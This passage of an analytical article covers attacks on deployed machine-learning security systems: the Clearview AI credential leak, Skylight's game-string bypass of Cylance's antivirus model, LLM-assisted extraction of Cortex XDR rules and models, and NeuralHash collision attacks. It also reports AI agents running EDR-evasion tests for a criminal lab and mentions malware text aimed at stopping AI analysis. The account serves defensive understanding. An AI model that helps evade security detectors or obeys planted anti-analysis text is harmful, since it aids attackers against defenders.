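Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, had a leak because of one wrong setting on a server, whereas Proofpoint's scores leaked while its filter was working as designed. An officer uploads a photograph, and Clearview's software searches for the same face among pictures the company has copied from websites, about 3 billion of them in 2020. Such systems usually use a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, or faceprint, and report a match when two faceprints are close enough. Someone hiding from the police could use inside knowledge of that network to look for a disguise that defeats it.

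Mossab Hussein, chief security officer of the Dubai security firm SpiderSilk, found Clearview AI's open server. TechCrunch, a technology news site, first reported the story in April 2020, and ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI source code cloud repository left exposed following security flaw* followed on 17 April.

### From the sign-up page to the videos

The server required a password, but its settings let anyone register a new account and log in. Hussein could therefore read Clearview's private repository, which stored source code and its past versions.

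The code contained credentials for fetching files from Clearview's cloud storage, so anyone who could read the code could use them. According to PromptRiskDB's *ClearviewAI Misconfiguration*, a copy of MITRE's record, the credentials gave access to applications, "raw videos and other data", and Slack access tokens, which let a program use the messaging service without a password.

| Item | What Hussein found | What an intruder might have done with it |
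|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code for Clearview's apps | Studied how the software works |
| Storage credentials | Working access to cloud folders | Opened or changed anything else they covered |
| Applications | Finished apps for Windows, Mac, iOS and Android, and test versions | Taken them apart, or replaced them with altered ones |
| Slack tokens | The tokens themselves | Read the company's private messages |
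| Videos | About 70,000, in one folder | Watched residents come and go |

The videos came from a camera at face height in the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building. The property company Rudin Management had been testing Insight Camera, a product that Clearview later discontinued.

According to MITRE's record, an intruder could have degraded the face recognition by tampering with future releases of the apps. That would have required credentials with write access, and the published accounts do not establish that the credentials had it. None of the accounts suggests that Hussein altered anything.

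### Whether the model was among the files

No account lists model weights or the scraped photographs among the exposed files. Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software* describes the code as the source from which Clearview compiles its apps. ITPro's *Clearview AI source code exposed in major security lapse* calls it the source code to the company's entire facial-recognition database, which suggests a larger exposure, but both outlets were retelling other reports. The phone app probably sends the photograph to Clearview's servers, since 3 billion pictures would not fit on a phone. If so, even a copy of the app may not include the network that compares faces.

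AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, warns that an intruder with access to training data could make the deployed model misclassify at will. But the only data its entry names are the videos, which Clearview said it had collected for debugging. An intruder who did reach training data would also have to alter it, not just read it, and then wait for Clearview to retrain the model on it.

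Nobody has reported that training images were exposed, though MITRE's phrase "other data" could conceivably include them. The code may have revealed the model's features and architecture, depending on how much of the system it covered. An attacker could have used the videos as realistic footage, at least for a lobby camera, to test a disguise on a proxy model.

### Clearview's reply

Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder, said the flaw "did not expose any personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers". He may be right about biometric identifiers if he meant faceprints and not pictures of faces. The 70,000 videos of people in their own lobby do seem to contain personally identifiable information, though he may have meant that the files carried no names.

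Clearview changed the exposed keys and, according to ITPro, carried out "a full forensic audit of the host" to confirm that no one else had got in. Such an audit can show who registered on the code server, but not whether someone used copied storage credentials from another computer. To rule that out, Clearview would also have needed the access records for its cloud storage. The public accounts do not say whether it checked them.

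Ton-That also accused SpiderSilk of extortion, but TechCrunch found that the emails between the two companies did not confirm this, according to Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps*. Inverse's *Clearview AI somehow gets even sketchier* explains that SpiderSilk had turned down a reward for reporting the flaw because accepting it would probably have barred the firm from discussing the flaw in public.

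### Why machine-learning teams leak keys

Training data and model weights are often too large for repository tools to handle well, so teams keep them in shared cloud storage, and their programs use a key to download them. The quickest way to give a program the key is to write it into the source code.

Researchers also do much of their work in notebooks, documents that hold code, notes and the results of running the code. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports on a month of scanning public repositories for secrets (keys, tokens and passwords) that still worked. The scan found more of them in notebooks than in any other type of file. A careful researcher may load a key from a separate file, as recommended, and then print the program's settings to check them, which saves the key in the notebook. Programmers can tell a repository to ignore certain files,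 but they can't use this to exclude only part of a notebook.

Copying spreads the keys further. In *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), Gu, Pu and colleagues studied public AI applications on three hosting platforms. They found that an official application of one platform, Replicate, contained an access token for the Replicate team's account on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. The same token had spread to the packaged files of 76 other applications. Copies also end up outside the company's control. Of the secrets Wiz found that affected companies, 56% were in employees' personal repositories.

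People are probably less careful with code they expect only colleagues to see. daily.dev's *GitGuardian Reports an 81% Surge of AI Service Leaks* cites a finding by GitGuardian, a firm that scans code for secrets, that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain them. When a wrong setting opens an internal repository, as at Clearview, outsiders can read code that was meant only for colleagues.

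### How many AI companies leak them

The most direct measurement of leaked secrets at AI companies is Wiz's *Exposure Report*, which SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) dates to November 2025. Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, leaving out the few with no presence on the code-hosting site GitHub. They searched current files, past versions of the code, deleted copies, logs, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. They also looked for newer types of key that common scanners miss. They found verified leaks at 65% of the companies, or around 30 firms.

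One unnamed company left a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository, and the token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Its employees also leaked keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, and these keys exposed the training data of many private models. Nobody has reported this kind of exposure at Clearview.

The 65% figure counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as the one whose token opened 1,000 models. Forbes chose the companies for their prominence in AI generally, not for making defensive models. Wiz sells secret scanning, and SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* repeats its figures without checking them. The study suggests that a company's size is a poor guide to whether it leaks secrets. One company with no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub had a leak, while another with 60 repositories and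 28 members had none. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no answer.

Gu and colleagues counted applications instead of companies and got a far lower rate. They found 3,418 different keys in 4,846 of 972,546 applications, or 0.5%. This is compatible with the higher rate for companies, because a company can have many repositories and years of old versions, and a single mistake in any of them is enough to count it. For this count they used an existing scanner and did not measure its accuracy themselves. Hugging Face already scans for secrets, yet 2,934 of the keys were in source code there.

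Even developers who followed Hugging Face's advice to store keys outside their code could leak them, because the platform's settings let any user read the running logs of a public application. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications that seemed to write stored keys into those logs. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed that 94 did. At that rate, about 175 of the 936 would have leaked keys.

Growth figures need more caution. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34%. But *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes GitGuardian's earlier count for 2024 as 23.77 million, which would make the rise only 21%. GitGuardian has probably revised its count. Programmers also submitted 43% more changes to public code in 2025, so the number of secrets per change fell slightly. The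 number of AI service keys per change rose, as GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of these keys, up 81%.

### What would have stopped Hussein, and where

Closed registration, where only an administrator can create accounts, would have stopped Hussein at the login page. It takes almost no effort to set up, and a company can check it by trying to register from outside. AVID recommends multi-factor login, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone. That would not have helped much here, because someone who registers his own account can usually link his own phone to it. AVID's advice to give each account the least access it needs would have worked better, because a new account could have started with no access to any code.

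Automatically scanning the source code for keys could have kept Hussein out of the storage, though the code itself would still have been open. A scanner compares text with patterns for known types of key. It can run before a programmer saves a change, when the company builds the software, and over the repository's past versions. Amazon, which hosted Clearview's storage, issues access keys in a recognisable format, so a scanner would probably have found them. Clearview would then have had to replace the keys, because deleting them from the current code leaves them in older versions.

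Scanners also raise many false alarms. *SecretBench*, a test collection described in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), contains 97,479 possible secrets found by searching 818 public repositories with 761 patterns. Manual checks found that only 15,084 were real, so there were more than five false alarms, such as dummy passwords, for each real secret. Programmers who see so many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. Scanners miss some real keys too, especially keys from new AI companies, if nobody has written a pattern for them yet.

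Users can also switch the protection off. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had published passwords and cloud keys in a GitHub repository after disabling the default setting that blocks users from publishing secrets. The repository dated from November 2025, and a GitGuardian researcher raised the alarm six months later. CISA said it had no indication that the incident had compromised sensitive data. An employer can enforce the setting on its own accounts but not on an employee's personal account.

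The CISA keys kept working for another 48 hours after the repository went offline. Owners often take much longer to revoke leaked keys. According to daily.dev, GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets leaked in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026. Short-lived credentials expire by themselves, often within hours, and the program using them requests new ones as needed. If Clearview's code had contained only short-lived credentials, they would probably have expired before Hussein read them. Such credentials also limit the damage when someone gains access to an owner's stored keys. Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access of this kind to its users' secrets in June 2024. Short-lived credentials help less against an attacker who collects fresh ones through a compromised tool, as in the later Cisco case.

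Separate storage would have limited what the credentials in the app code gave access to. If Clearview had kept the lobby videos in another storage account with its own key, Hussein could have found the apps without finding the videos of residents. A program that builds a phone app doesn't need to read model weights or training data either, so those should also be stored separately. This would slow researchers down, because they often need the code, data and models together and would have to request access to each.

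An inventory of copies lists where each dataset or set of weights is kept, who is responsible for it and when to delete it. It would not have kept Hussein out, but the videos came from a trial of a product that Clearview dropped, and a deletion date might have prompted someone to remove them before he got in. After a leak, the owner can also use the inventory to see which models and data an intruder could have reached. It covers only the copies that people report, so it would have missed images that a contractor copied without permission, as Perceptics did with photographs of travellers.

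## Cylance's antivirus model, shipped to every customer

Clearview could have kept outsiders away from its code by closing registration, but makers of endpoint products, which are security software that runs on the computer it protects, do not have that option. The product must decide whether a program is safe before the program starts, and users will not wait long. Asking a server takes time, and the computer may be offline, so makers install a model on the computer, along with the code that measures each file's features. Anyone who buys the product or downloads a trial has a copy of both.

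That copy is more useful to an attacker than a mailbox behind a mail filter. The attacker can test any number of files on it, disconnect the computer from the internet so that Cylance never sees the failed attempts, and reverse-engineer the software.

The Australian firm Skylight Cyber did this to CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product, and published *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) on 18 July. BlackBerry had bought Cylance, the product's maker, earlier that year for $1.4 billion. Cylance's business depended on its model, which it had trained on about a billion files, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Skylight's Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini say they are not AI experts. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the project, including writing the post, took them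 about a week. They chose Cylance partly because its product was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, which was harder.

### Inside Skylight's copy

Cylance's log recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. Skylight therefore had the same kind of feedback that Pearce and Landers got from Proofpoint's headers. Patents and public talks helped the researchers understand the design. The model was in an encrypted file, but every copy of the product contained the means to decrypt it, since the product had to use the model. Skylight also ran Cylance's scoring code outside the product and could get a score for any file.

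The product first turned each program into a list x of 7,000 features. It then multiplied the list by three matrices, A, B and C:

score = φ(C φ(B φ(A x)))

Matrix A reduces the 7,000 features to 256 intermediate values, B turns those into another 256, and C turns these into a single number between −1 and 1. The log showed this number multiplied by 1,000. After each matrix multiplication, the antivirus product applied a simple curve, φ, to every value. Without the curves, the three matrices could be combined into one, and the model would be linear, like the mail filter with three features. This is how a small neural network normally works, though Skylight thought the matrices approximated one. The matrices hold about 1.86 million weights, which fit in a file of a few megabytes.

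Skylight therefore knew the features, the kind of model and the weights, and lacked only the training data. Ashkenazy and Zini looked for features that were easy to change, rather than computing gradients as an attacker in the research literature would. They noticed that many of the features depended on the text strings inside a program. Adding text that a program never uses does not affect what the program does.

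They also found a list of exceptions. After the model scored a file, the product compared the file with a few dozen stored points, called centroids, each representing a family of programs. If the file was close enough to one, the product overrode the model's score. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added the list as a quick way to correct the model's mistakes.

Moving malware close to a centroid would have meant changing thousands of features, so the researchers dropped that idea. But the centroids had names, and one was named after a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the model to stop it from flagging the game, and that the model was now too likely to classify any file containing the game's text as safe. They bought the game and added text from it to a version of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords from a computer's memory, which raised the file's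 score from −852 to +999.

The weights contributed little to this attack. Skylight mainly needed to know that text affected the result and which program Cylance had made an exception for. The product could have worked without readable names in the list, and probably without scores in the customer's log. Removing them would not have stopped a determined attacker, but it would have made the attack take longer than a week, with little downside for Cylance.

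### How many files got through

Skylight tested the method on the Center for Internet Security's ten leading malware samples for May 2019, then on 384 malicious files from online collections. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, includes a figure from Cylance's own tests.

| Files | Account | Share that passed |
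|---|---|---|
| Ten leading samples | Skylight Cyber | 100% |
| 384 malicious files | Vice | About 84% |
| The same files, after a stronger treatment | Skylight Cyber | 88.54% |
| Malicious files tested | CERT/CC | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal test | Cylance, quoted by CERT/CC | 50% |

The 100% figure comes from the summary of Skylight's post. The body says only that almost all of the ten samples changed from very bad scores to good ones, so one or more may have improved less. Neither Cylance nor CERT/CC describes the files behind the 50% figure, so it is hard to compare with Skylight's results.

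CERT/CC concludes that the attack would take little effort at either rate. Even at 50%, an attacker who tried several pieces of malware against a private copy of the model would soon find one that got past it.

### Cylance's reply

BlackBerry (2019) objected to Skylight's claim of a "universal" bypass. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product had other protections, including memory defence and script controls.

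Skylight called the method universal because the same added text worked on almost any malicious program. Its researchers had bypassed other antivirus products before, but had needed to adapt each program separately. The method was not universal in the stricter sense, since Cylance's product still caught at least 11% of the 384 files. But a trick that works on most malware without adaptation is very useful to a criminal with little skill.

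BlackBerry's point about other components is harder to assess. Skylight ran altered files on virtual machines (simulated computers) with Cylance's product active, and the product blocked none of them, but Skylight's post doesn't give the number of files or list the optional protections that were on. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the model took precedence. A signature for known malware is of little help if the model can override it.

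Cylance added tamper checks to the code that measures features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. By 21 July it had fixed the scoring on its own servers, and it planned to update customers' computers over the next few days.

In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported a test in which SE Labs altered malware using Skylight's technique and others, and the new version of CylancePROTECT detected every variant. BlackBerry requested the test, and its post does not give the number of files. On 7 September, Skylight wrote that its method still worked on Cylance's home edition and that it could not check the enterprise edition. CylancePROTECT is the enterprise edition, so both reports may be right.

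Ashkenazy had expected a slower fix. He argued that the model favoured games because it had once raised false alarms on them, so removing the bias could bring the false alarms back. Permeh expected retraining to be quick, and it seems to have been. But neither BlackBerry nor SE Labs published the corrected version's false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the fix increased false alarms.

CERT/CC doubted that the changes would stop similar attacks. It expected the remaining features to leave enough room for tampering, because attackers had fooled neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. Šrndić and Laskov's attacks on PDFrate five years earlier are some evidence that file structure is not enough to stop them.

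### The dispute over disclosure

Security researchers usually give a product's maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it, but Ashkenazy went to the press before contacting Cylance. He told SearchSecurity that Skylight considered its finding a passive bypass, not a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the way Skylight published its findings completely irresponsible.

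Skylight's distinction is a weak defence, since customers are exposed in either case. Skylight at first withheld the name of the game and the added text, and it gave Cylance the technical details after publication. But on 7 September it released both, in the same update that said the home edition was still vulnerable. By then Cylance had had seven weeks to act, but home users could not fix the product themselves.

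Criminals read this kind of research. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a testing lab that Sophos linked to ransomware attacks. The group behind the lab seems to have taken possible techniques from the blogs of Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and another security firm. The lab had one machine for testing malware against Sophos's product and another for testing it against CrowdStrike's, which Skylight had struggled to get in 2019. AI agents, one of them running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, read the research, prepared the machines and ran the tests.

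Sophos found the group's lab after a computer in a customer's network raised alerts about files from a testing directory. Palo Alto Networks' *TA Phone Home* (2024) describes a similar case, in which an extortionist installed the company's endpoint product on a virtual machine to test a bypass tool. The attack on the real target failed, and the investigation gave Palo Alto Networks a view of the extortionist's operations. Neither account mentions an extracted model. Having a copy of a product also lets attackers test it from outside, as they did in both cases.

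### What language models changed by 2026

Taking a product apart used to require a specialist with plenty of time. In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, Elze (2026) reports that language models cut this work from weeks to days for five commercial endpoint products. Elze works for TrustedSec, a firm that companies hire to test their security by attacking their systems. The language model mapped each product's code, summarised it and compared versions, while a person checked the results and made the difficult judgements. The same approach worked on all five with small adjustments, which Elze attributes to the products' similar designs.

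SpecterOps, which also sells attack testing, published a more detailed example in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026). Chester repeatedly ran one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models on a copy of the files of Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product, with notes carried over from one run to the next. He reports that OpenAI's model recovered thousands of signatures, 9,350 rules about suspicious behaviour and seven machine-learning models, and built programs that could run those seven models outside the product.

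The models are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree sorts a file by its features and ends in a number, and the product adds these numbers to get a total S. It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

The model for Windows programs uses 22,977 features, while the one for Visual Basic scripts uses only 707. An ensemble of trees, such as PDFrate, has no usable gradient, so an attacker has to find improvements by trial and error. An attacker with a private copy needs only computing time to run these trials.

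### How far others can check these claims

Chester tested some of his results on a running copy of Cortex XDR. He triggered alerts that the extracted rules predicted, and got a normally blocked action through by meeting the conditions of an exception in the rules. He gives less evidence for the machine-learning models. He shows that the extracted model for Windows programs gave clearly different scores to two files. He doesn't show that the installed product gave the same scores, or that anyone used the model to get malware past it.

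VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* reports that another firm, InfoGuard Labs, also decrypted Cortex's behaviour rules and found exceptions that were too broad. This gives some support to Chester's account of the rules but does not confirm what he says about the machine-learning models. He also says that SpecterOps has extracted the rules, signatures and models of every major vendor's product, but he publishes no evidence for the other vendors' products.

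Elze's claim is even harder to check because he does not name the five products or give the hours spent on each. TrustedSec and SpecterOps both gain business if companies doubt the endpoint products they use, but both firms also do this work for a living, so they are well placed to notice when it becomes faster.

*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports measurements from a third firm, Intezer, which had AI agents rebuild the source code of a piece of malware from the finished program. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Intezer did not publish how long this took or what it cost. The result makes Elze's and Chester's claims more plausible, but an endpoint product is much larger than the malware, whose rebuilt source ran to about 3,100 lines.

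Palo Alto Networks does not appear to have replied publicly to Chester. Dark Reading's *Evil XDR* describes earlier research on Cortex in which Shmuel Cohen of the security firm SafeBreach found rule files in plain text on his own computer and turned the product into malware. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAN-SA-2024-0005* (2024), an update detects and prevents the technique, and the company knew of no malicious use. Two years later, Chester still found some rule data in plain text, so the company had apparently blocked Cohen's attack without removing all readable rules from customers' machines.

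Palo Alto Networks' *Fighting AI with AI* describes testing Cortex against an autonomous AI attacker and adding new detection models as a result. These changes may improve detection, but they do not address what someone can learn from the files on a customer's computer.

### Hiding the local model

A maker can encrypt the model or obfuscate the code, which means rewriting it to work the same way but be much harder to follow. Cylance did both, and Skylight still needed only about a week. Encryption gives little protection here because any computer that runs the model must be able to decrypt it.

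Obfuscation may be more useful against language models, because they can read only so much and an attacker will pay only so much to run them. Elastic Security Labs, part of a company that makes an endpoint product, tested this in a week-long project in April 2026. *The Cost of Understanding*, its report on the project, found that heavy obfuscation greatly increased the time and cost of analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, and that new countermeasures were cheap to develop. However, the benchmark used a small puzzle program, and the project covered only defences against reading code, not against running it. Even if obfuscation hides how a score is computed, an attacker with a working copy can still get the score, as Skylight did when it ran Cylance's scoring code without first working out everything inside it.

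### Keeping part of the decision on a server

An attacker cannot take apart a model that stays on its maker's server. When Intezer's agents rebuilt Slack, a workplace messaging program, they had no copy of its server software, so they wrote a substitute based on Slack's documentation and the messages its app exchanged with the server. That may be good enough for a messaging service, but imitating a malware-detection model on a server requires many queries, which the maker can count.

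The maker can also fix a server immediately, as Cylance did. Apple's image detector, NeuralHash, runs on users' devices, but Apple designed a second check to run on its server.

If 85% of altered files pass the local model and a server model catches 80% of those, only 17% get through. The benefit shrinks if the two models share features and training data, because a file that evades one will often evade the other. The server should therefore use different evidence, such as how many other computers have the file or what the program did after it started. Despite his success with Cortex's local rules, Chester says that only a fraction of such a product's value comes from detection on the computer itself.

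A server check takes time and may require customers to send private files to the maker. It also fails when the computer is offline, so the maker must then either block unfamiliar programs, which annoys customers who are travelling, or rely on the local model alone. Elze found that some products reduced their protection or reported less in certain legitimate states, such as when they lost the server connection. An attacker who can read the product can learn how to trigger those states.

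### Retraining and varying the model

Permeh said that Cylance retrained its models about every six months, and customers did not have to install each new version. Suppose analysis used to take four weeks and now takes five days, and that each new model forces the attacker to start again. The table shows the share of a model's life during which the attacker could use the results.

| Time between models | Analysis takes four weeks | Analysis takes five days |
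|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 84% | 97% |
| 30 days | 7% | 83% |

Monthly retraining would have almost completely defeated an analyst who worked slowly, but it does little against a fast one. The real benefit is probably smaller than this suggests, because attacks that work on an old model often work on its successor too. Elze also notes that comparing two versions shows what the vendor changed, including flaws it fixed without announcing them. This makes weaknesses easier to find in the old version, which customers who delay the update are still running. Retraining works better when it also removes the features that attackers exploit, as Cylance's fix did.

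A maker could instead give customers different models, so that a trial copy would not match the one on the victim's computer. If only the weights or thresholds differ, most attacks will probably transfer. Using different features would help more, though the REPLICANT experiment suggests that many attacks would still get through. The maker would have to train each version, test it for false alarms and investigate errors that only some customers see. None of the accounts of Cylance or Cortex describes a test of such a scheme. An easier first step would be to leave out exceptions that a particular customer does not need, such as those for games when an office has none on its computers.

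### Controls that ignore the model's verdict

Elze advises companies to assume that attackers already know what their endpoint product misses. Many of his recommendations work regardless of the model's score. Application control, for example, lets a computer run only programs that the company has approved, so it blocks unapproved malware even if the file contains text from a game. But staff cannot install a new program until someone approves it, and a company with many specialised programs may struggle to keep the list current.

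Other controls limit what malware can do once it runs. Windows can protect the passwords in its memory from tools such as Mimikatz, and companies can keep administrators' accounts off ordinary workstations. Sign-in records can show that someone is using a stolen account from an unfamiliar place, even if the endpoint product reported nothing. Elze also recommends decoy files and accounts that nobody has a reason to touch, so any use is suspicious.

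CERT/CC gave similar advice in 2019. It told companies to also check downloads at the mail server or web proxy, and told antivirus makers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), Juraj Janosik of the antivirus maker ESET says some of these extra layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells several such layers, but Janosik was commenting on a real malicious script that contained text meant to make AI tools stop analysing it.

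Extra layers of defence help only if they work independently. Cylance's product also used signatures, but its model's verdict could override them. Extra layers can also have weaknesses. Chester got past one of Cortex's behaviour rules by using an exception written into it, without having to evade a machine-learning model.

### Vendors can look first

Elze points out that vendors can run the same analysis on their own products, with the advantage of source code, test systems and reports from customers' computers. He thinks attackers will still be faster, because they can use a finding within days. A vendor needs weeks or months to confirm the finding, test a fix and release it in stages.

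Cylance corrected its server scoring within three days of Skylight's post, which suggests that the delay is partly a choice. But a hurried fix to an endpoint product can block legitimate programs on many computers, so some of the testing is hard to skip. A vendor that does the analysis before release can fix the flaws it finds without racing attackers.

Vendors could start by checking their lists of exceptions. Skylight found its game in Cylance's list, and Chester and InfoGuard both found usable gaps in Cortex's. Vendors add exceptions to stop false alarms, often in a hurry, and customers don't complain when one is slightly too broad. A vendor could search for broad exceptions automatically and test whether malware that meets their conditions gets through. It could then tie each exception to an exact file or to the software maker's digital signature, though an exception for an exact file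 would need a new entry after every update.

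## Apple's NeuralHash detector, extracted from the device (2021)

In August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known child sexual abuse images among the photos that people upload to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. It planned to run part of the detector on customers' own devices, as endpoint antivirus does. Google and Microsoft already searched for such images on their servers, according to Vice's *Apple defends its anti child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*. Apple wanted to find them without being able to look through everyone's photos. Later that month, a developer published a working copy of the neural network the system relied on.

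### From a photo to a 96-bit code

A hash is a short code computed from a file. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one pixel of a photo gives a completely different code, so an altered copy of a known image would not match. A perceptual hash gives similar-looking pictures the same code, or nearly the same. NeuralHash is Apple's perceptual hash, and Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. A neural network M with 1.8 million weights turns a photo x, resized to 360 by 360 pixels, into 128 numbers. The software multiplies these by a fixed matrix B and keeps only the sign of each result:

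code = sign(B · M(x))

This gives 96 bits, with a 1 for each positive result and a 0 for each negative one. Training teaches the network to produce similar numbers for a picture and an edited copy of it, so most bits of the two hashes should match.

Apple (2021) stressed that it had not trained NeuralHash on abuse images. The network can detect only whether a new photo is probably the same picture as one on a list, not whether it shows abuse. Child-safety organisations would compute the codes for that list, since Apple does not have the images. Apple would use only codes that at least two organisations, under different governments, had each submitted.

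The phone would compare each upload with an encrypted copy of the list without learning the result. It would attach a "safety voucher", an encrypted record containing the result and a reduced copy of the photo. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account passed a set number of matches, initially 30. Apple would then check the reduced copies on the server with a second perceptual hash, and a person would review the confirmed matches before Apple reported anyone.

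Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to protect innocent users from chance errors. It had found 3 false matches in 100 million ordinary photos, but assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, if errors are independent, this threshold keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, even for a library of nearly 6 million photos. The Educated Guesswork blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that this calculation does not apply to an attacker, who can send someone 30 pictures specially made to match.

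### How the network became public

The NeuralHash network was already on people's phones. Schneier (2021) reported on 18 August, in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, that a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had found it in iOS 14.3, an earlier release of the iPhone's software. Ygvar rebuilt the network and published a way to convert it to an open format. Vice dates the publication to 18 August, while a report quoted by OSnews dates it to 17 August.

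Within hours, Cory Cornelius made a collision, a pair of different images with the same code. Others soon published tools for making more. Roboflow, which sells image-recognition software, also found two pairs of different images that shared a code by chance.

Anyone could now study the architecture and weights, though not the training data or the list of codes. Apple's design would have hidden match results from the phone, so its owner could not have learned from the system whether an altered photo still matched. But an attacker with a copy of the network can compute the photo's code before and after each change.

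### False matches and missed matches

An attacker might want to cause a false match or a missed match. In a false match, a harmless picture gets a code that is on the list, which could frame its owner or flood Apple's reviewers. In a missed match, an abuse image gets a code that is not on the list, so the system ignores it. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a later Educated Guesswork post, explains that only the false match requires a code from the list. Encrypting the list therefore doesn't prevent missed matches, and it only partly prevents false ones, because someone who has a known abuse image can compute its code with the extracted network.

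Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and tested both failures using only harmless pictures. They published the results at a conference in 2022. To test false matches, they used a list of the codes of 20,580 dog photos and altered each of 10,000 other images to match the nearest code on it. To test missed matches, they altered the same 10,000 images to change their codes.

| Failure sought | What the attacker could alter | Success rate |
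|---|---|---|
| False match | Any pixel | 90.81% |
| Missed match | Any pixel | 100% |
| Missed match | Only pixels along edges | 99.95% |
| Missed match | As few pixels as possible | 98.21% |

Pictures altered to produce a false match usually looked much the same as before, though some had visible patches of colour. Aiming for the nearest of 20,580 codes made the task easier. An attacker who knew only one code from Apple's list would find it harder, but could try many starting pictures.

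Struppek and colleagues counted an attempt to avoid a match as successful if it changed at least one of the code's 96 bits. That would be enough if Apple required codes to match exactly, which was the interpretation in Educated Guesswork. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, interpreted Apple's documents to mean that near matches would also count. The difference probably matters little to an attacker who has the network, because Struppek and colleagues could also change half the bits of every image's code without greatly changing how the image looked.

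The researchers also tried ordinary photo edits, which require no knowledge of the network, on about 1.28 million images. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of the hash bits, but some simple edits changed more than a quarter, so keeping the network secret would not have prevented missed matches. An attacker who has the network, though, can make changes too small to notice and check that they worked.

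### What Apple said about the copy

Apple told Vice that Ygvar had extracted a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that Apple did not plan to use the extracted version. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Struppek and colleagues thought an updated network would very likely have the same weaknesses, because attackers could still compute or estimate its gradients.

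Apple also said it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. It had invited security researchers to inspect the code on the device to confirm that it compared photos only with the abuse list. But Apple had not published the details of NeuralHash, so outsiders had to reverse-engineer the software to check this.

Apple's better argument was that a second, non-public hash on its servers would catch forged matches before people reviewed them. Apple had already described this safeguard a few days before Ygvar's publication. Schneier wrote that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". That criticism is unfair about false matches, for which Apple had planned the second hash and human review, but it better fits how Apple treated missed matches.

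### What a secret second check can repair

To frame someone, an attacker would need pictures that fool both hashes. The attacker can use the extracted network to learn how to fool the first hash, but it gives no direct way to test a picture against the second. Struppek and colleagues agree that a server-side hash unavailable to the attacker would make false matches less effective.

The second hash must also be independent of the first. If it only scrambled NeuralHash's output, for example, its codes would differ, but any two pictures that collided under NeuralHash would still collide. Educated Guesswork speculated that Apple's second hash had a similar structure but used different features, and called for Apple to publish how often the two hashes made the same mistakes.

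Roboflow tried something similar with CLIP, an image-recognition network from OpenAI, and found that CLIP could tell colliding pictures apart. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because nobody had designed those pictures to fool CLIP as well.

The second check would not have caught abuse images that NeuralHash missed. Unlike a server that checks the files a local antivirus model has passed, Apple's server would have applied the second hash only to photos that NeuralHash had already matched.

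Suppose a secret hash recognises 90% of known abuse images, even after someone has altered them to escape NeuralHash, and wrongly matches 1% of forged harmless pictures. The table combines these invented figures with the success rates Struppek and colleagues measured. It does not account for Apple's threshold or human review.

| Arrangement | Altered abuse images missed | Forged pictures matched |
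|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash on the device only | 100% | 91% |
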